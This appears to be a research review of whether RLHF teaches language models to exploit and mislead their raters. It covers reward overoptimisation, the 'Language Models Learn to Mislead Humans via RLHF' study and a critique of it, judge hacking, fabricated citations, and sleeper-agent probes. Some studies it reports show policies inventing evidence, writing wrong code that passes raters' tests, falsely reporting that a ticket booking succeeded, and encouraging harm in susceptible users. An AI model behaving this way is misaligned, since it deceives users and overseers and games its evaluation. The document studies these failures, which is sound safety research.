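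| | Share of worst answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation mostly moves probability from the middling answer to the best one, while strong optimisation moves it to the worst answer, which was initially too rare to do much harm.

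More data postpones this problem, but each addition helps less. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In their theory, the largest achievable gain in gold score grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so going from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 percent. Their measurements fitted this curve closely. A plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest proxy, so I put more weight on the steeply diminishing returns than on the exact formula.

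That experiment selected or reweighted the answers of a fixed policy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when a policy is trained with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In a medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds overoptimisation in RLHF, in methods that train directly on preferences, and in selection among finished answers. Overoptimisation isn't inevitable, because it depends on which answers the proxy's errors favour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy with the same constant error everywhere still ranks answers perfectly.

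All these results concern the gap between a training reward and some other automated standard. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out the labellers' own mistakes, such as choosing an answer that only appears to be what they want. The level-2 view is mainly about those mistakes. Overoptimisation therefore shows that a policy can exploit an evaluator without modelling it, but not how policies come to exploit human credulity. Developers can at least show a policy's high-scoring wrong answers to new raters. If the raters approve them too, people share the error that the policy is exploiting.

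### Tests that separate the meanings

Fooling the raters it was trained on doesn't show that a policy reasons about them, because a learned habit that fits their errors would fool them just as well. A useful test is to change the rater without retraining the policy.

One way to test whether a policy reasons about its raters is to swap the rater mid-conversation. The policy answers a series of questions and sees a verdict on each, and the new rater rejects exact dates without a source. A policy with a fixed habit will keep giving unsourced dates. One that models its rater should adjust, but so might one that only learns which answers fail. If the policy also starts adding sources to its statistics, which the new rater hasn't judged, that is stronger evidence because it suggests the policy has guessed why she rejected the dates.

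The tester could instead warn the policy that its reader looks things up, as with the quotations earlier. But the policy may take this as a request to be careful, which it could follow without modelling how the reader judges. Højmark and colleagues give two further reasons not to put such statements in the prompt. The model may not believe them, or it may recognise a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

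Their alternative is to change the model's beliefs by further training on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of the model reads that graders prefer one coding style and users prefer the opposite, and another copy reads the reverse. The measure is

gap = R(graders prefer f, users prefer the opposite) − R(users prefer f, graders prefer the opposite)

where R is how often the model uses style f. The conflict between graders and users is essential, because a model that learned only what graders like might assume that users like it too. The documents never show an AI model using either style, so there is no behaviour in them to copy.

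A positive gap is evidence that beliefs about the grader affect the model's behaviour, and the gap grew during the training of OpenAI's o3. This supports the claim that the network models its evaluator, but not necessarily the claim that it reasons about the evaluator each time it answers. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs. Measuring the gap also requires changing the model. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to automated graders, mostly on short programming tasks, so it would need adapting for human raters.

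Another test is whether a policy can win over raters it wasn't trained on. Suppose a policy is trained with raters who trust exact dates, and it picks up a habit of including them. It then faces raters who distrust exact dates but are won over by admissions of uncertainty. The habit would fail with these raters, so if the policy works out what kind of raters they are and wins them over without retraining, it must have something more general than the habit. New raters who also trust exact dates can't provide this test, because the habit would work on them too.

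Reasoning is the hardest of the three to establish. A policy may write out reasoning about the reader before answering, but Højmark and colleagues note that written reasoning often doesn't fully match what a model then does, and that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them. A better test is to edit the passage about the reader and see whether the answer changes. To test for unwritten reasoning, researchers would have to intervene on the network's internal activity.

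### What the levels can still predict

Supporters of the level-2 view can accept most of this, because the basic version of their view is only about outputs. A mathematical result also supports them. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, derive the best response of a player who moves second and is penalized for departing from a reference policy. This response is the same reweighting as in the three-answer example, with the player's payoff in place of the reward. The paper's game rewards disagreement among preference models, but the formula holds for any payoff. A player who calculates perfectly and a fully trained policy with no notion of a rater would therefore give each answer with the same probability.

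This makes the level-2 description useful even if it doesn't describe the mechanism. Someone who knows which cues the raters trust, and that the reward model has learned to reward those cues, can predict which ones will become more common in the policy's outputs without looking inside the network. The mechanism may hardly matter for predicting the effects of another month of training against the same reward model.

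Whether a policy reasons about its raters matters once a rater changes. If the policy only has habits, a rater who learns to discount bare dates has an advantage until the next round of training. If the policy models its raters and can tell that this one has changed, it may switch to a different cue in its next answer.

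## Whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing

If feedback training puts a policy one level above its raters, approval should rise faster than correctness, and raters should approve more wrong answers after training than before. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this most directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by having people judge a policy's answers from before and after RLHF. They found both effects in a reading task and a programming task. Other researchers later re-ran part of the code and found faults that change what the reading result means.

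### Raters before and after RLHF

In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the policy answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. It chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, the policy wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average). Both policies were small models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming.

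Wen and colleagues fine-tuned these models on examples of each task and then applied reinforcement learning with three training rewards, two for reading and one for programming:

- A task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions.
- A general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
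- The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues designed a programming reward that imitated how raters check programs. In a pilot study, raters mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the level-1 rater in this task is someone who trusts a program because it passes a few easy tests. Wen and colleagues therefore scored programs on the two benchmark tests that the starting policy's programs passed most often. This score's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than the correlation between raters' verdicts and actual correctness (0.49).

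Thirty-five native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, rated the answers for the reading task. They had the full passage and three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether the model had written an answer before or after RLHF, and no one saw the same question twice.

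Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The false positive rates are the most informative numbers because they cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF. Each reading question had two options, so raters in that comparison saw the same wrong answer with a different argument, and the increase in approval must come from the arguments.

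Error rates rose for 71 percent of raters with the task-specific reward, 76 percent with the general reward and 90 percent in programming, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. Raters didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes for reading answers from both policies, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on earlier ones (558 seconds against 540).

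The reading policy made up evidence even before RLHF, but raters often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, the made-up evidence fit the answer. In one case, the policy supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented economic statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The arguments also became more consistent, whereas earlier ones sometimes started out defending one option and ended defending the other. This differs slightly from the earlier quotation example, in which the policy added a cue to more of its wrong answers, because here training made an existing cue more convincing.

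In programming, wrong programs written after RLHF passed all of the three to five tests that raters wrote on the spot, though none of those tests had appeared in the policy's training. Wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test. In one pair, only the later program got past the rater, even though it passed just 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests and the earlier program passed 58.3 percent. Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict raters' tests. A simpler explanation seems sufficient, though. Easy tests resemble one another, so a program that passes two of them will probably pass a few more. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read, so raters depended more on their tests.

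Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness and had raters judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose far less than under the imperfect rewards. This is good evidence that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the larger rise in false positives. In the reading task, however, the correctness reward didn't depend on the policy's arguments, so the arguments were poor and raters often answered that they were unsure. The low false positive rate in that task therefore doesn't mean that the policy had become more candid.

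Their last experiment tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Probes had previously been almost perfect at catching a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger. On the RLHF policy, the probe did little better than guessing. The policy may have no internal sign that its program is wrong, or it may have one that this probe missed.

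### What the code revealed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) say they had planned to build on these results but became suspicious when they re-ran the reading experiment. Their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues released already chose B for 88.5 percent of questions.

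The cause seemed to be missing text. During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it rated 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage, so they couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. A policy that can't find the right answer, and whose reward doesn't depend on finding it, can only improve its score by arguing better.

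Chandna and colleagues then trained new policies with the general reward model. With the original set-up, reward again rose while accuracy fell from about 52 to about 50 percent. Next they gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason step by step before it answered. With all three changes in place, accuracy rose with reward, from 49 to 72 percent.

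To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as reward rose. This shows that the policy needed the full passages to learn the right answers. It also contradicts their claim that the original fall in accuracy was "entirely due to" the missing information, since the information was still missing in this run. The model or the prompts must matter too. For example, the new prompts described a checker that marks whether each quotation matches the passage, which would make invented quotations less likely to succeed.

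The two teams also differ in what they count as a bad outcome. Chandna and colleagues look for reward rising while accuracy falls, but Wen and colleagues claimed only that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. If reward still rose in the run with restored cuts, where accuracy stayed near chance, that result would be quite close to the original claim.

Only a study with human raters could settle whether the training makes wrong answers more convincing, and Chandna and colleagues did not run one. Their 72 percent is a very good result for accuracy, but it doesn't directly measure the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. Suppose raters approved 70 percent of wrong answers both before and after training. If the share of answers that were wrong fell from 50 percent to 28 percent, the share that were both wrong and approved would fall from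 35 percent to about 20 percent. People would be misled less often overall, even though each wrong answer was just as convincing as before.

The original team replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design, because they wanted to see what happens under flawed supervision. They stood by the word "unintended" because they hadn't prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the policy to deceive anyone. They said a reward model that couldn't see the passage was meant to imitate a rater with no time to check a long article. They also defended truncating the inputs, saying that popular training software often does this and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may well do the same.

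The point about intent seems fair, since a developer can build a reward that is easy to exploit without wanting the policy to exploit people. The point about the reward model is partly right. Real raters do miss invented quotations, but the raters in this experiment had the passage and three minutes to search it. The defence of the cuts is the weakest. Some developers may truncate inputs, but anyone who noticed that the policy couldn't see the relevant text would treat this as a bug. An appendix to the paper lists the training inputs without a passage, but the main text describes the whole pipeline as standard, and most readers would have believed it.

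### What remains of each result

In the reading experiment, raters approved the same wrong answers more often after RLHF, and faults in the training code don't change that. But given those faults, the result shows only that training produces more convincing arguments when the policy can't work out the answer and the reward can't check it. People do ask models questions that are too hard for the model to answer and for a rater to check. But the experiment can't show what a policy learns when it could raise its reward either by being right or by being persuasive. In the one run where both were possible, accuracy rose by 23 points.

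The run that rewarded true correctness presumably used the same shortened passages, yet raters' false positive rate hardly rose. If it did use them, being unable to see the full text isn't enough to make a policy more misleading, and the reward also has to favour convincing arguments.

The programming result holds up better. About 30 percent of the problem descriptions exceeded the 384-token limit, so the policy sometimes saw only part of the problem. The same limit applied to its programs, which might have encouraged dense code. That could explain why the programs became harder to read, which the reward didn't otherwise encourage. Chandna and colleagues measured this truncation but trained no new programming policies, and they would be somewhat surprised if it accounted for most of the effect. In most cases the policy saw the whole problem and could have earned its reward with a correct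 program.

The programming experiment also had only ten raters, and the increase in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049). Its reward was a hand-built imitation of raters' habits, not a model trained on their ratings. The result is decent evidence that a policy trained to pass an evaluator's quick check will write wrong programs that pass similar checks by people, but it is weaker evidence about the reward models that companies use.

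### Training against a judge that has the whole problem

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran a cleaner experiment, with language models as judges that had everything they needed to check the answer. The policies solved school-level maths problems, and the judge read the whole problem and the solution and estimated whether the final answer was right. It didn't see the reference answer, but it could in principle have solved the problem itself. The table shows four of the twelve pairings, all with Qwen2.5 models, over 150 training steps.

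| Judge | Policy | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |

(The false positive rates come from training answers and the other columns from held-out problems.)

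None of the twelve pairings raised average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. When Wang rewarded the policies for correct answers instead, the larger one gained about 5 points, so the judges had kept it from improving. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain under either kind of reward, but when rewarded for correct answers it didn't collapse as it had under the weakest judges.

This pattern resembles the one Wen and colleagues reported, and missing text can't explain it. The better a judge was at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start, the less deeply the policy eventually fooled it. Wang found less support for the idea that the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how soon the policy fools the judge. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the policy with the larger gap fooled its judge sooner.

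However, the results don't transfer easily to people. In one answer that the judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Most human raters would catch that if they added up the numbers. Wang's policies were also tiny by current standards, and they were trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which leaves them freer to exploit a judge than a typical RLHF policy.

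### Signs in released models

Fabricated citations are a good place to look for the same effect in ordinary models, because citations make an answer look reliable and few readers check them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, medicine and science to twelve open-weight checkpoints, taken from different stages of the same models' training. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8 percent in the base models to 56.7 percent after post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the three base models, and the difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points.

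Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86 percent of the time, mainly because they cited more. An evaluator who counts sources without looking them up would therefore reward this increase in citations.

That still doesn't show that the reward is the cause. Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it didn't, even with three added checkpoints. Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, and a model that tries to supply a citation whenever someone asks for one will invent some when it can't produce a real one. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven, which seems right. Some of the rates are also upper bounds, because the AI judge that looked up the citations had search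 problems during part of the study and marked some real works as fake.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after RLHF more directly. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48 percent increase. In a marketplace test, all four kinds of misleading language the study tracked became much more common. The increases were smaller on political questions, ranging from about 4 percent for paltering (using true statements to mislead) to nearly 10 percent for weasel words. The level-2 view predicts this combination of higher ratings and more misleading language, but the study didn't measure whether anyone came to believe something false.

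### Training on what changes people's minds

If approval depends partly on persuasion, rewarding persuasion directly should exaggerate the effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on persuasive outcomes alone substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. The reward favoured whatever changed beliefs most, whether or not it was honest. Some of the fabrications were deceptive and others were hallucinations, but the reward did not depend on which they were.

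*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) provides the best counter-evidence from human participants. In the study, 835 Americans gave their views on ten political issues before and after reading a text about each. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on persuasive arguments made it change attitudes more (an effect of 0.30 standard deviations). Further training on pairs of arguments, one of which had changed earlier readers' views more than the other, added almost nothing (0.03). If learning from human reactions reliably made models more persuasive, this last stage should have had a larger effect.

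I don't think this counts heavily against the level-2 view, because that stage taught the model to prefer the better of two existing arguments. It left out the search for new high-scoring answers, on which the case for a level-2 policy rests. Dalmiere and colleagues also describe a much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 76,977 participants, in which a judge model picked the most persuasive of several candidate answers. In that study, prompting and training for persuasion did more than model size to make models persuasive. Both experiments concern political opinions, though, where readers can't be right or wrong in the way a rater of a maths answer can.

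### How often newer models mislead people

Studies of finished models can show how people respond to wrong answers, but measuring what RLHF contributed requires comparing each model with the version from before its RLHF training. Companies rarely release that version of their best models. No published study appears to have repeated the part of the 2024 experiment with human evaluators on a frontier model.

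The results for ordinary use are fairly reassuring, since AI analysis corrected people's answers far more often than it misled them. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered a question, read an AI model's analysis and could then change their answer. GPT-5.1's analysis led them from a wrong answer to the right one in 25.6 percent of cases and from right to wrong in 2.4 percent. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 20.0 and 1.2 percent.

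A low rate of harm can occur alongside a high false positive rate, because an accurate model rarely gives wrong answers that could mislead people. Suppose an analysis is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the reader starts with the right answer in all of those cases. If harm occurs in 2.4 percent of all cases, about half of the wrong analyses misled the reader. Experimenters therefore need to show people many wrong answers to measure how convincing they are.

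*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment of that kind, with an AI that was right exactly half the time and 25 participants in each condition. Participants who saw the AI's reasoning or an explanation judged more of its answers correct. The study measures "false trust", the share of approved answers that are wrong, which differs from the false positive rate. A participant who approved every answer would have a false trust of 50 percent and a false positive rate of 100 percent.

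Models can also mislead people effectively when told to. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 were better at steering people to wrong answers than humans who were paid to do it. This ability makes the level-2 view more plausible, but following an instruction to mislead differs from learning to mislead from ratings.

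Feedback on the model's record gives people some protection. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models argued for false answers to science questions and were very persuasive. People who could see how the advice turned out relied less on an advisor that had been unhelpful, though still more than its record justified. Even those who noticed that an advisor was unreliable couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or trying to mislead them. Raters in RLHF usually don't get this kind of feedback.

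The choice of reward also matters when human readers make the final decision. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether a text was written by a human or an AI, with hints from a language model about what to look for. With hints from leading models, people were right 51.3 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The team then trained a model to write hints that would lead readers to the right answer, as predicted by a simulator fitted to 21,263 human decisions. In a new experiment, people given these hints were right 63.7 percent of the time, 8 to 12 percent better than with alternatives that included training on an AI judge's preferences and training on the model's own accuracy. Human reactions can therefore be a useful training signal when the reward is whether people end up right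 rather than whether they like what they read.

### Approval from end users

Everything so far concerns people or models that act as judges. An annotator is paid to assess answers, usually under instructions, and has no personal stake in them. An end user, by contrast, presses thumbs-up because the conversation went well for her. She may not have been thinking about correctness, and the policy can influence her mood, her beliefs and what she does next before she gives her rating. Chatbot Arena falls in between, since its users compare answers but write their own prompts.

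Developers already train on this kind of approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with live users' reactions. The developers say a policy trained on this signal alone would put too much weight on a positive tone, so they combine the signal with separate checks on factual accuracy and safety.

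Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far a policy might go to get positive feedback. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and repeatedly updated it on the reactions of simulated users. In one scenario, the user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking system returns an error that only the assistant can see. Users reacted badly to news of the error, so the policy learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy scenario, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted encouragement. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

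The team then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when just 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the policy learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and trying to filter out the harmful conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

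The users were other language models, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the users' reactions aren't realistic for most people. The susceptible users were also unusually easy to spot, because the prompts that generated them asked for signs of gullibility or dependence. Real people show these traits less clearly, although a long conversation history would presumably help a policy find them. The experiment shows what a policy can learn from users who reward harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how common such users are.

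Carroll worked on both this experiment and the re-examination of the reading task, and the two positions are consistent. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback. They doubt that the reading experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF, where annotators can at least try to check whether an answer is right.

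## Whether language models can work out how an evaluator reasons

A policy that could work out how its raters judge would be harder to deal with than one with fixed habits, because it could change its approach when the rater changed. When current models read a description of an opponent or grader, they usually find the reply that suits that opponent or grader. The evidence that they can work out someone's reasoning from past decisions is much weaker, and it comes from games rather than ratings.

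### Why each depth needs its own action

An experimenter can infer a player's depth of reasoning from its actions only if different depths lead to different actions. The earlier coin game doesn't meet this condition, because each best reply is to claim whatever the other player leaves. The levels therefore alternate between the same two claims, and level 2 always looks like level 0. Zhang and Sarkar found this problem in a negotiation game that other researchers had already used to measure how deeply language models reason.

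They call a game distinguishable up to depth K if

a(j) ≠ a(k) for all 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K

where a(k) is again the action of a level-k player. Any game with a limited number of actions fails this condition at some depth, because the sequence of best replies eventually has to repeat. If the sequence passes through eleven different actions, the game can separate levels 0 to 10 at most.

Another drawback of famous games is that models have probably read the solutions, so Zhang and Sarkar altered three classic games and built a fourth.

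| Game | Rules | Actions from level 0 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Number request | Choose from 50 to 70 and receive that number, plus 24 for being exactly 2 below the opponent or 8 for being exactly 1 below | 70, 68, 66 … 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid from 0 to 10 for a prize of 12; both players pay their bids, and a tie splits the prize | 0, 1, 2 … 10 |
| Demand game | Demand from 1 to 20 out of a pot of 20; if the demands exceed the pot, the lower one gets 80 percent of its demand and the higher one nothing | 20, 19, 18 … 11, 9 |
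| Ring | Five players in a circle choose from 1 to 20 and receive that number, plus 10 for being exactly 3 below the left neighbour and 3 for being exactly 7 above the right one | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

In the first three games, a model could reach almost every correct answer by finding the first step and repeating it. The ring game can detect this shortcut because repeating the first step eventually gives a wrong answer. Subtracting 3 each time gives 20, 17, 14, 11 and then 8. But if both neighbours choose 11, choosing 8 earns 18 points, while choosing 18 earns 21 points.

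### Described opponents and past moves

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9. The correct play was always one level above the opponent's.

In one condition, the model read a description of its opponent. For levels 0 to 3, the description was a few sentences long, for example about a basic strategic thinker who assumes that others are naive. From level 4, it named the level and explained what it meant. In the other condition, the model read no description but could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included random errors. The table gives the percentage of correct actions. The results for past moves are from the lowest of three noise settings.

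| Game | Described: Sonnet 4.6 | Described: other three models | Past moves: all four | Past moves: within one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number request | 49.0 | 88.5–91.0 | 80.5–90.5 | 81.0–90.5 |
| All-pay auction | 54.0 | 87.5–92.5 | 10.0–18.0 | 77.5–89.5 |
| Demand game | 49.0 | 83.5–88.0 | 0.5–2.5 | 0.5–6.0 |
| Ring | 41.1 | 71.1–86.7 | 55.0–65.6 | 56.1–71.1 |

Three of the models did well when given descriptions of their opponents, even in the ring game. Against the deeper opponents, Sonnet computed each best reply correctly but tended to stop one level short. These errors began at about the point where the descriptions changed from sentences to numbered levels, so the wording may have caused them rather than the depth. The models' actions also closely matched what they wrote about their opponents.

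When models were given the opponent's past moves, accuracy stayed high in the number request but fell below 3 percent in the demand game. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that inferring an opponent's level is much harder than reading a description of it. They may be right, but the scoring probably explains much of the drop. It counts only the best reply to the opponent's intended move as correct, even though the 30 past moves contain errors that a sensible player would allow for.

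A level-1 opponent in the demand game aims for 19, but with this much noise it demands 19 only about 41 percent of the time and almost always less otherwise. The answer scored as correct is 18, which earns nothing when the opponent demands 18 or slightly less, and averages 5.9. A demand of 15 averages 10.5 but counts as wrong.

A player could know nothing about levels and simply pick whatever does best against the opponent's usual mix of moves. The published payoffs imply that this player would score about 80 percent in the number request, 10 percent in the auction and close to zero in the demand game, much like the four models. In the auction, it would usually bid one more than the scored answer, which would explain why so many of the models' bids were one level out. It would get a little under half of the ring games right, which is worse than the models did. Zhang and Sarkar don't make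 this comparison.

High accuracy doesn't show that a model inferred the opponent's level either. If an opponent in the number request nearly always plays 64, the model only has to subtract 2 and doesn't need to identify 64 as a level-3 player's choice.

When the past moves came from a non-strategic opponent, the task called for one best reply, but the models' actions also corresponded to several steps too many. Taken at face value, this suggests that a policy that infers how deeply its rater reasons might overestimate that depth and write for a more sceptical rater than the one it has.

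However, the non-strategic opponent in this condition played at random, while the scored answer was the best reply to a single fixed move. Zhang and Sarkar caution against comparing the two conditions at this level. Against random bids in the auction, the scored answer of 1 earns 0.64 on average, and a bid of 10 earns 1.45. A bid of 10 is the best reply to a random opponent, even though it looks like ten steps of reasoning.

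Explicit reasoning about the opponent correlated with better results. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, marked whether the text each player wrote before choosing described the opponent as thinking about the player's own choice.

| Model | Accuracy with such reasoning | Accuracy without it | Share of trials with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 21.4% | 10.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20.6% | 15.7% | 39.3% |
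| Qwen 3.6 27B | 29.6% | 12.4% | 28.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40.3% | 19.3% | 6.0% |

All four models did better in trials where they reasoned this way, but this doesn't show that the reasoning helped. The figures appear to pool all three noise settings, and a clear pattern of moves might both prompt a model to think about its opponent and make the answer easier to find. Zhang and Sarkar also suggest that the better models reason this way more often, but in their figures Sonnet did so least and had the highest overall accuracy, about 21 percent against 17 or 18 for the others.

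### Adjusting to an opponent or repeating a learned answer

A model might instead reason at the same depth every time it plays a given kind of game, whatever its opponent does. Teo (2026) argues for this view in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, after testing Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the two-thirds guessing game, larger models generally guessed lower, but the 3-billion-parameter model was erratic, and the largest guessed 44.44 at every setting, which matches none of the usual levels.

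The evidence for a fixed level comes mainly from a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens in every round, and each token put into a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. The group gains from contributions, but each player earns more by keeping the tokens. People start by giving about half and then give 0.91 tokens less each round on average. Models of every size gave slightly more as the rounds went on.

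The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. Yet in a known final round, it almost always gave its usual amount, although nobody could retaliate afterwards. Teo concludes that the model recognises the type of game and retrieves a matching response, without reasoning backwards from the end.

This may well be true of those models, but they are old and come from one family. Teo notes that larger models in another benchmark stopped cooperating in the last round. The models that Zhang and Sarkar tested also adapted their play to each opponent described to them, which a player with a fixed level of reasoning wouldn't do.

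In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the estimated reasoning levels of six models hardly changed from one opponent to another, but the opponents were the same six models, so there may have been little to adjust to. When the models could see all past rounds, their average levels rose from 0.66–1.13 to 1.03–1.54. This rise might not reflect deeper reasoning, because Nagel's students also moved towards the equilibrium with feedback without thinking further ahead.

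### Winning people over without working them out

A model that persuades an audience it never trained with might have worked out how that audience thinks. Cheng and You trained their small sender against only one receiver, a Llama model. In three-round conversations, training raised the average change in that receiver's stance from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. This made the sender roughly as persuasive as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (0.44), but far less persuasive than DeepSeek-R1 (1.27). Training also raised the average change from 1.34 to 1.67 with a Mistral receiver and from 0.80 to 0.86 with a Qwen receiver, though the sender had trained with neither.

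The sender had therefore learned something that wasn't specific to one receiver. It could have been a generally more convincing style rather than a way of working out how each receiver reasons. Cheng and You report that the trained sender included more information and stated its claims with better-judged confidence, which might persuade almost any audience. A harder test would use receivers who react in opposite ways to the same style.

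*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separated persuasion from working out what the other side thinks. A persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. The target did not know four of the nine relevant facts. Revealing the right two won the target over, but revealing all four led to a different choice, so the persuader had to know what the target already knew and wanted. In some games the persuader could see this information, and in others it had to ask or guess.

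The target in the first experiment was a computer program that weighed facts rationally and answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked. The later experiments used human targets, first with preferences that the experimenters assigned and then with their own. The table compares OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with human persuaders.

| Target | o3, information shown | o3, information hidden | People, information shown | People, information hidden |
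|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| People with assigned preferences | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own preferences | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

o3 did very well against the program when it could see what the target knew and wanted, but no better than chance when that information was hidden. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. With the information hidden, it persuaded about half of the people with assigned preferences while asking only 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues report that the facts revealed in those conversations would have persuaded the program only 2 percent of the time.

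Bad choices by the people don't mainly explain this, since their choices were almost never worse for them than the program's would have been. They sometimes volunteered what they cared about, and they could pick the persuader's option when it was no worse for them, which the program wouldn't do. The comparisons with people are small, especially in the last experiment, where o3 played only 18 games with the information shown and 23 with it hidden. Still, they suggest that a model's poor score on inferring what someone thinks is weak evidence that it can't persuade people.

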